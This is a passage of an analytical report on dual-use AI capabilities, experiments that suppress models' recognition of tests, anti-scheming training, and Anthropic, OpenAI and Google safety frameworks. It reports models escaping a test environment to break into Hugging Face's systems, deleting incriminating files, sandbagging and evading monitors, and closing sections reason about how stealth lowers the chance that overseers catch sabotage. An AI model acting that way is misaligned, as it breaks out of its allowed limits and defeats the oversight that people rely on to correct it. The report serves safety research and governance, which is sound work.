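An honest model may still be good at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' honesty scores on MASK with how often they won a social game as the impostor. The correlation was −0.16 and could easily be due to chance. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives developers no reason to treat a good honesty score as evidence that a model lacks the skill to deceive.

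Later studies have found that safety scores measure several different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three abilities. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing requests (a correlation of 0.01). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked them differently. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept they were meant to measure. A developer who wants to know whether training has separated two uses of a capability should therefore test each use in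 more than one format.

Small samples can also suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well models recognised harmless records of an agent's work with how well they avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer deliberately removes knowledge related to biological weapons, which comparisons between models can't show. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version dropped all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.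 A gentler version used a small classifier late in training to put back harmless documents.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted relearning the topics, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But although they could not recall the missing information, they could still reason about it when someone supplied it in the prompt.

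Finding no loss in unrelated abilities does not rule out a loss of useful ones. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need some of the virology that the filter removes. Society may accept that loss for weapons knowledge, but for the five competences, the related uses are the ones needed for oversight.

Most of these capabilities are also skills rather than bodies of fact, which makes them hard to filter out of training data. A developer can list terms that identify documents about dangerous pathogens, but no such list would identify the text that teaches theory of mind, because almost every novel contains characters with false beliefs. The same is true of text that teaches persuasion. Removing detailed accounts of attacks might weaken a model's skill at exploiting software, but the model would still learn where programs fail from ordinary discussions of bugs.

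Situational awareness is a better candidate, since it depends partly on facts about how developers build and test models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model trained on text with discussion of AI filtered out behaved badly less often than one trained on unfiltered text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced bad behaviour far more than filtering did, and these documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

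This experiment changed how models tended to behave, which is different from making them worse at recognising tests. A model trained without text about AI evaluations might still recognise a test from an invented-sounding company name or a temptation that is too convenient. It would also be less useful to researchers designing better evaluations. Adding good examples avoids that drawback because it doesn't require removing knowledge from the model.

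Developers can also leave out training exercises that teach the risky skill. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's 2026 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 made large gains in coding but was weaker at cyber offence than Anthropic's strongest models, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. This suggests that a model can improve greatly at programming without improving equally at attacking software. But Opus 5 also differs from those models in other ways. A clean test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the exercises and one without, and compare how well they repair and exploit software flaws.

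### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic has tested what happens when a model's internal signs of recognising a test are suppressed. The method resembles Lindsey's experiments on injected thoughts, except that the researchers push the activations away from a pattern:

*h* − *αv*

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 attempt at this with 14 patterns related to tests, fiction or fakery. One set of 100 scenarios tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The unaltered model mentioned being tested in over 80 per cent of these scenarios and never misbehaved in them.

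| Scenarios | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 general temptations | 0 | Up to 8 or 9 per cent; 5 per cent or less for most patterns |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 0 | 0 |

Suppressing ten random patterns of comparable strength caused no misaligned actions in the first set, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios, so by a crude calculation, recognition of tests could account for as much as three-quarters of the newer model's improvement there. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 per cent, it would account for only a small part. The three-quarters estimate may be too high because it uses the largest effect among 14 patterns.

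It could also be too low, if suppression left some recognition in place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose output contains a marker that depends on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Altering the model's activations had a weaker effect.

One test scenario for Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard the results are to interpret. The model had a chance to delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. It refused without mentioning a test, but deleted the files when one pattern was suppressed. Unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal. But the altered model also skipped the reasoning that usually comes before such an act, and Anthropic acknowledged that the change might have impaired its thinking.

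Later models gave similar results. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that suppression moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. It had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6.

The increase in cooperation with misuse is evidence that recognising tests and recognising misuse may be partly the same skill, since both involve noticing that a story doesn't add up. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two explanations Anthropic offered for a similar result with that model. The model might be easier to misuse in real conditions than in tests. Or considering whether a situation is a test might be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would do the same in real conditions. If the second explanation is right, training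 this suspicion away would make test results more natural but also make the model easier for swindlers to fool.

A developer could tell the explanations apart by replaying real misuse attempts that the model had refused, with recognition suppressed. If the model then complied more often, recognition would be protecting people outside tests as well.

These experiments temporarily altered finished or nearly finished models to see how they would behave. Training a model not to recognise tests would be riskier, because the model might learn to hide the signs that researchers look for. During most of the later training of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran detectors for evaluation awareness and other traits on every transcript, but never used their scores directly as a training signal, so the detectors remained useful for finding problems.

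Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. Anthropic found cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 appeared to know that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but complied anyway.

### Training a model not to act covertly

Another approach leaves a model's abilities alone and tries to make it less inclined to misuse them. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that they had trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or sandbagging. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

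But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that recognising a test makes covert actions less frequent. They could not rule out that more frequent recognition explained part of the improvement.

The published rates put a rough limit on how much it could explain. Assume that recognition always stops a covert action and that training had no other effect. For the rate to fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent, the model would have to recognise the test in about 97 per cent of the cases in which it would otherwise have acted covertly:

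1 − 0.4/13 ≈ 0.97

If the model newly recognised only half of those cases, recognition alone would have reduced the rate to 6.5 per cent, and something else must have caused the rest of the fall. That would be good news, but the calculation requires the true rate of recognition, and a model's written reasoning shows only the cases in which the model mentions it.

Even a real change in propensity may be incomplete. Schoen and colleagues also tested the training on a model that already had a hidden goal. The training mostly stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further adversarial testing found misbehaviour. The experiment did not try to remove the abilities that covert action requires, so a later change in the model's aims could bring the behaviour back.

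### How far each competence has been separated

The table combines these experiments with results from the earlier studies of each competence.

| Competence | Separation of the two uses | Cost in useful ability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Partly shown for honest reporting; not achieved for recognition of tests | Suppressing recognition increased cooperation with misuse and may have impaired reasoning |
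| Calibration | Useful side improved; effect on harmful use untested | No loss of accuracy in the clearest case |
| Persuasion | Partly shown with instructions; untested with training | About 15 per cent of the effect of arguing against conspiracy theories |
| Theory of mind | Untested | Unknown |
| Code understanding | Partly shown with access controls; suggestive evidence from training | Some harmless requests blocked |

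OpenAI's training for honest confessions is the encouraging result for self-knowledge. It makes the useful side more dependable but does not remove the information a model would need to evade oversight.

The argument for calibration relies on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which guessed less than its predecessor without losing accuracy. Control evaluations could test whether the model also got better at judging when it could break a rule without being noticed.

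Persuasion is the capability whose helpful and harmful uses have been measured most directly. In Costello and colleagues' trials, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it less persuasive, and the effect was far larger when it argued for conspiracy theories than when it argued against them. But anyone who writes a model's instructions can omit that requirement. Training a model to use only accurate claims would protect more people if the training held up against contrary instructions. Mythos 5.1 will assert falsehoods on request, which is a reason to test whether it would.

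For code, Anthropic separates users as well as abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards. Anthropic lets the public version look for vulnerabilities in source code, but classifiers block riskier requests. Vetted organisations can get broader access. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers also block some harmless work. This arrangement limits misuse by the public, but it doesn't address the risk of a misaligned model, which would have the same skills in both versions.

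Theory of mind has the least evidence. Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that removing the skill would make models much less useful. Training a model to correct people's mistakes, even when leaving them uncorrected would help it finish a task, looks more promising. Researchers could use the reviewer scenario described earlier to test whether such training works.

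## What published safety frameworks say about these capabilities

Developers cannot yet train a model to keep the useful side of these capabilities and reliably lose the risky side, so they need rules for models that have both. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older than Google's, and OpenAI has announced a revision.

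Each company writes its own framework to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the Code). OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and also uses it to comply with a California law. The last column of the table therefore shows how OpenAI applies the Code, and other companies may apply it differently.

| Competence | Anthropic | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google | OpenAI: framework for the EU Code |
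|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge, including situational awareness | Implied in one threshold, through "subterfuge" | Only studied, under sandbagging | Situational awareness is a named part of a threshold | Situational awareness is part of the loss-of-control tiers |
| Calibration | Absent | Absent as a risk, but listed as a safeguard | Absent | Absent |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Removed in 2025; social engineering is studied under autonomy | Named as a threshold, marked exploratory | Named as a risk, without tiers |
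| Theory of mind | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Code understanding | Part of the thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Part of the cybersecurity and self-improvement thresholds | Part of the cyber and AI research thresholds | Part of the cyber and loss-of-control tiers |

None of the four texts names theory of mind, although all of them deal with deception or manipulation in some form, and deceiving a reviewer depends on it. One advantage is that a model can get better at working out what people believe without triggering a threshold, because the companies set their thresholds on harmful abilities that the skill can contribute to. The disadvantage is that none of the texts requires a developer to measure the skill.

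### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns the automation of research. The fourth, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, bears most directly on oversight. It combines four conditions:

- People rely heavily on the systems.
- The systems have extensive access to sensitive assets.
- They have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously.
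- They have at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge.

Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about its own safety.

Reliance and access describe how people use a model, so the same model can be above the threshold in one job and below it in another. If a company gave a model control of its training software, the model could cross the threshold without learning anything new. The company could bring it back below the threshold by withdrawing that access, without reducing the model's code understanding or theory of mind. A threshold based on reliance and access therefore suits dual-use capabilities much better than one based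 on a test score.

The drawback is that the threshold is vague. Anthropic doesn't define "subterfuge" or attach numbers to "moderate" and "plausible", so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

A model with good aims can still cross the threshold, because the definition concerns what the systems could do if someone or something directed them towards sabotage. Evidence about aims matters at the next stage, when Anthropic recommends that a developer whose systems cross the threshold make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of code review, restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether the model can sabotage work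 unnoticed, and evidence that it is not prone to deceive.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and since February 2026 Anthropic has kept them separate from its own plans. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For misaligned systems, the company's own plan is to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It commits to delay in two narrower situations, both involving models that could automate AI research: when it has a clear lead, and when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Karnofsky's version of an if-then commitment had no conditions about competitors.

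Anthropic expects to follow its recommendation on misaligned systems but doesn't guarantee that it will, because AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Its policy therefore treats evaluation awareness as a reason to distrust evidence and sets no separate threshold for it. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also asks analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

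### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI reserves its strictest rules for what it calls tracked categories. A capability belongs there if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
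4. Net new: people could not cause the harm with the tools of about 2021, at least at that scale or for that cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing feasible to prevent it once it was under way.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open up an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

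Research categories are for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. Two of the five research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover much of what this report calls covert capability. Undermining safeguards includes deception, collusion with monitoring models, and planting vulnerabilities in safety code.

OpenAI defines both of these as an "ability and propensity". A model that could hide a flaw in monitoring software but showed no tendency to do so would not clearly fall into either category, whereas under Anthropic's definition its good behaviour would not exempt it. OpenAI's definition is less likely to include a capable but honest model, but it relies on tests of propensity, which a dishonest model can pass if it recognises that it is being tested.

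The responses also differ from those for tracked categories. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must either bring out the model's real performance or assume a cautious upper limit. For example, if a model scored 40 per cent on a biology test and evaluators thought it might be capable of 70 per cent, they would use 70. If a model can undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work, but only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category. This requirement would not apply to a model that was excellent at fooling its monitors but below High in biology, hacking and AI research.

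This arrangement treats deception as something that makes other dangers harder to control. That makes sense if a model needs one of the tracked abilities to do severe harm, but the arrangement would miss a model that did the harm by misleading people who already had the necessary power, such as the reviewers who approve its successor.

### The dispute over persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria given the framework's definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and gave as examples its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. It also said that its product rules already prohibit political manipulation, and it promised to keep studying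 persuasion and investigating misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but noted that the first version of the framework counted a model as Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. He argued that no response by society could cope with such a model, and that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI's o3 model also recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research category.

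OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, but the stronger objections concern severity and speed. The shifts of opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials mostly faded, and they fell far short of convincing almost anyone of anything. Changes of opinion also usually spread slowly enough for other people to respond. Measurability is unlikely to be the problem, because randomised trials measure persuasion directly. Novelty is also a doubtful objection, because the criterion counts harm at a new scale or cost as new, and a model can hold thousands of conversations for less than it costs to hire one canvasser.

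So OpenAI had a reasonable case for not tracking persuasion, but a much weaker one for leaving it out of the research categories, which don't have to meet the criteria. The long-range autonomy category already includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access. Society-wide measures also don't address persuasion aimed at overseers. For example, labeling text as AI-generated doesn't help a reviewer who already knows that a model wrote the argument and finds it convincing anyway.

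The framework OpenAI wrote for the EU Code covers harmful manipulation again, describing it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. That document also has a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. This could explain why manipulation qualifies in one document and not in the other. But OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation, and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand. Neither document sets a level of persuasive ability that requires new safeguards.

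### Where OpenAI's revision stands

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to an unreleased model's break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

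OpenAI gave no date for the new version. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still applied the existing Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 text. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards from research to public release. As of early December 2026, OpenAI still did not appear to have replaced version 2.

### Google DeepMind's levels for manipulation and stealth

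Google's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1 of its framework added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

Google sets a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it marks as exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can manipulate people enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with what would happen without generative AI.

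Google doesn't explain how manipulative capabilities differ from persuasive ones. A chatbot that uses sound evidence to talk thousands of people out of a conspiracy theory also changes beliefs systematically and substantially, and only the condition about harm keeps it below the capability level. Evaluators therefore can't determine whether a model has reached that level by measuring only how far opinions move. If they skip the harm condition, they could restrict a model for explaining vaccines well.

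For models at this level, Google recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, though not against the most capable states. It argues against costlier security because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI used a similar argument about society's defences to drop persuasion from its framework altogether. Google's conclusion seems better, since slow harm and social defences are good reasons for lighter safeguards but not for ceasing to check whether a model has the ability.

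The manipulation level covers misuse by people. A model that misled its own overseers would come under a different part of the framework. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google had a separate exploratory domain for misalignment. It was built around instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve an aim. Version 3.1 merged this domain with the one for automated AI research, and there is now a single tracked level called Stealth and Situational Awareness.

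A model reaches this level if its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. A model that recognises every test but can't hide its actions should stay below the level, because both abilities are required. The phrase "cannot rule out" also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model with both abilities reaches the level if the evidence is too poor to rule out that risk.

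Google's response is fairly mild. It will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as building security infrastructure. It can accept the risk if its defences are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. Otherwise it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model can therefore keep useful situational awareness, but with closer oversight.

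This is a sensible way to treat a dual-use competence, but Google may accept a model at this level because of evidence about its propensities, and a model with that much situational awareness may well recognise the tests that supply the evidence. Observations from real use, or from models in which researchers have suppressed the ability to recognise tests, would be more convincing than another set of good scores.

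### Capabilities, propensities and affordances under the EU Code

Like the EU Code, Google's framework takes in propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. In the framework that OpenAI wrote for the Code, capabilities get the most detailed treatment. Its tiers for loss of control combine several competences with autonomy:

| Tier | Awareness and deception | Skill at complex work |
|---|---|---|
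| 1 | Shows basic situational awareness when testers draw it out; deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts |
| 2 | Can reliably evade detection by various methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Roughly matches an expert; can plant flaws in software that survive expert review |
| 3 | Has enough awareness and stealth that monitoring cannot reliably reveal whether it is evading control | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects |

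Current models don't match these descriptions exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced unprompted remarks about being tested, which goes beyond the first tier's "when elicited". But the second tier requires reliably evading every monitor, which is far more than recognising a test. OpenAI marks the tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

Nearly all the descriptions concern what a model can do. Propensity appears mainly in an example for the second tier, which describes a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Affordances matter more after release. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its published risk assessment if the way people use a model, or its integration with OpenAI's systems, materially increases the risk. Giving an existing model new access can therefore lead to an updated assessment even if its abilities haven't changed.

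### Whether the texts credit protective uses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to crediting these capabilities for their safety benefits. It describes cybersecurity as a capability that helps protect vulnerable systems as well as attack them, and says that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Its examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include training for uncertainty estimation, which can improve calibration, and supervising models' actions with other AI models, which need to understand code. OpenAI gives these safeguards as illustrations and does not commit to using them.

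Google takes defence into account in its cyber threshold. If someone stole the weights of a model at that level, automated cyber-defence and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage, so Google considers costlier security unwarranted. Google is counting defences in the world at large here, not how useful a particular model is to defenders.

Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified. It can judge this for a model as a whole, without working out how much a single improvement, such as better code understanding, has helped its monitoring.

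In each framework, the protective use can affect how a company responds to a crossed threshold, but not whether a model has crossed it. If two models are equally good at exploiting software but one repairs twice as many flaws as the other, both cross the same cyber threshold. In the formula from the theoretical argument, the threshold depends on the harm *h*, and the gain *g* matters only when the company decides how to respond. The response can still preserve much of the gain, for instance through the wider access for trusted users that OpenAI and Anthropic both list among their safeguards.

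In a separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI makes a fuller case for the protective side, though this does not change how it classifies a model. It argues that AI has opened a brief "defender's window" and that governments should help get advanced models to the people who protect important systems.

The frameworks also set no minimum standard for capabilities that make a model safer. A new model could be more overconfident than its predecessor, or worse at reporting its own mistakes, without crossing any threshold.

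### What the documents cannot establish about practice

A company may act on a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also handles some legal requirements in separate compliance documents, which may cover capabilities that its main policy does not.

OpenAI's 2025 framework listed AI monitoring of agents as a possible safeguard, but in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI also predicted in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first.

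How much a framework constrains a company depends largely on how strictly the company interprets its wording. For example, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Zach Stein-Perlman's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the second version clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together. But because OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work, the review concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leaders can overrule it or decide without it, subject to review by the board.

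Readers also cannot tell from a framework who carries out the work it describes. The text of OpenAI's framework, for example, was the same whether or not the company still had a preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026).

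Outside reviewers can settle some of these questions if they get enough access. Anthropic commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were sound. The company must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one.

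OpenAI has begun to publish another kind of evidence. In September 2026 it released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In November it began bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors working inside the company could check, for example, which training runs its monitors cover.

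## What happened when models reached or neared thresholds

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber rating

In early August 2026, an unfinished OpenAI model called Astra did so well in security tests that the company could no longer rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, which none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI published this conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without waiting for further tests to confirm it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

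OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure from July, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI had not released. Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The company later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

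OpenAI rated Sol High, one level below Critical, so its framework required safeguards only before release. The break-in happened during testing, so that requirement did little to prevent it.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Fortune (2026) noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. But in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems. A bad enough accident might have led to the same pause without any threshold.

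OpenAI put the work that resumed under much heavier monitoring. Classifiers read a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Monitoring requires the ability to understand code and recognise deception, so OpenAI was responding to a dangerous level of skill partly by using more of the same skill. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

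On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. During this test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

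OpenAI released Astra two days later but gave only a small group access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The group included the US government and companies that OpenAI had already approved for security work, Fortune (2026) reported. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

For the public version, OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring. In tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The classifiers and monitoring would then have to stop it.

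OpenAI acknowledged that these protections would cause more friction than it ultimately wants. They can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and sometimes interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Axios wrote that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were growing.

### A more capable model that misbehaved less

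After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would repeat it. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the models had been running in July and added surrounding security systems as bait, which the models were not supposed to touch. With the cyber safeguards off, Sol targeted these systems in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

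A threshold based on capability ranks Astra as the more dangerous model, but in this situation Sol was the one that misbehaved. The risk depends on both propensity and ability:

break-ins per test = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of Sol's attempts would succeed and 80 per cent of Astra's would. Sol, which made an attempt in 56 per cent of tests, would then break in during 5.6 per cent of them (0.56 × 0.10). Astra would break in less often than Sol if it made an attempt in fewer than 7 per cent of tests, since 0.07 × 0.80 is also 5.6 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule for rare harms, 43 tests without an attempt would be enough to conclude that Astra's attempt rate was probably below 7 per cent. A fairly small number of tests without an attempt can therefore be good evidence that a more capable model is less likely to break in,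 although a break-in by Astra might do more damage.

This assumes that Astra behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI designed the bait after the incident and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the result is better evidence about similar temptations than about unfamiliar ones. The result would also be weaker evidence if Astra recognised the bait.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra has more control over its visible reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

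This complicates another encouraging result. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flag count alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved half as often, or just as often while the monitors caught half as much of it. The first explanation is more likely, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Astra's conduct also improved in the bait tests, where OpenAI could check its actions as well as what it wrote.

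Because Astra was also Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required the company to show that its safeguards would still work against a model with this ability to evade monitors.

### Anthropic's claim about covert capability

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

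The argument behind the rating is set out in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in certain contexts. For each kind it uses the same formula:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

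The formula is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so the conclusion depends on the estimates. Many of these rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this claim were false.

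The claim matters because Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that its models aren't inclined to commit it. That inference works only if Anthropic would have noticed sabotage. One part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that some would fall under monitoring, and that staff would catch at least one. Suppose that half of all attempts fall under monitoring. The chance of catching at least one then depends heavily on the model's skill:

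| Invented model | Share of monitored attempts noticed | Number of attempts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its actions poorly | 60 per cent | 10 | 97 per cent |
| Hides its actions well | 5 per cent | 10 | 22 per cent |
| Hides them well and chooses its moments | 5 per cent | 2 | 5 per cent |

Self-knowledge and theory of mind would help a model hide its actions, and calibration would help it choose when to act. As these abilities grow, Anthropic's argument weakens even if the model behaves well. A model with good aims might be able to predict how its reasoning looks to a monitor and which of its actions staff will check. Its record would be as clean as before, but a misaligned model with the same abilities could have produced that record too. Passing a test is likewise weaker evidence of good aims when more misaligned models can pass it.

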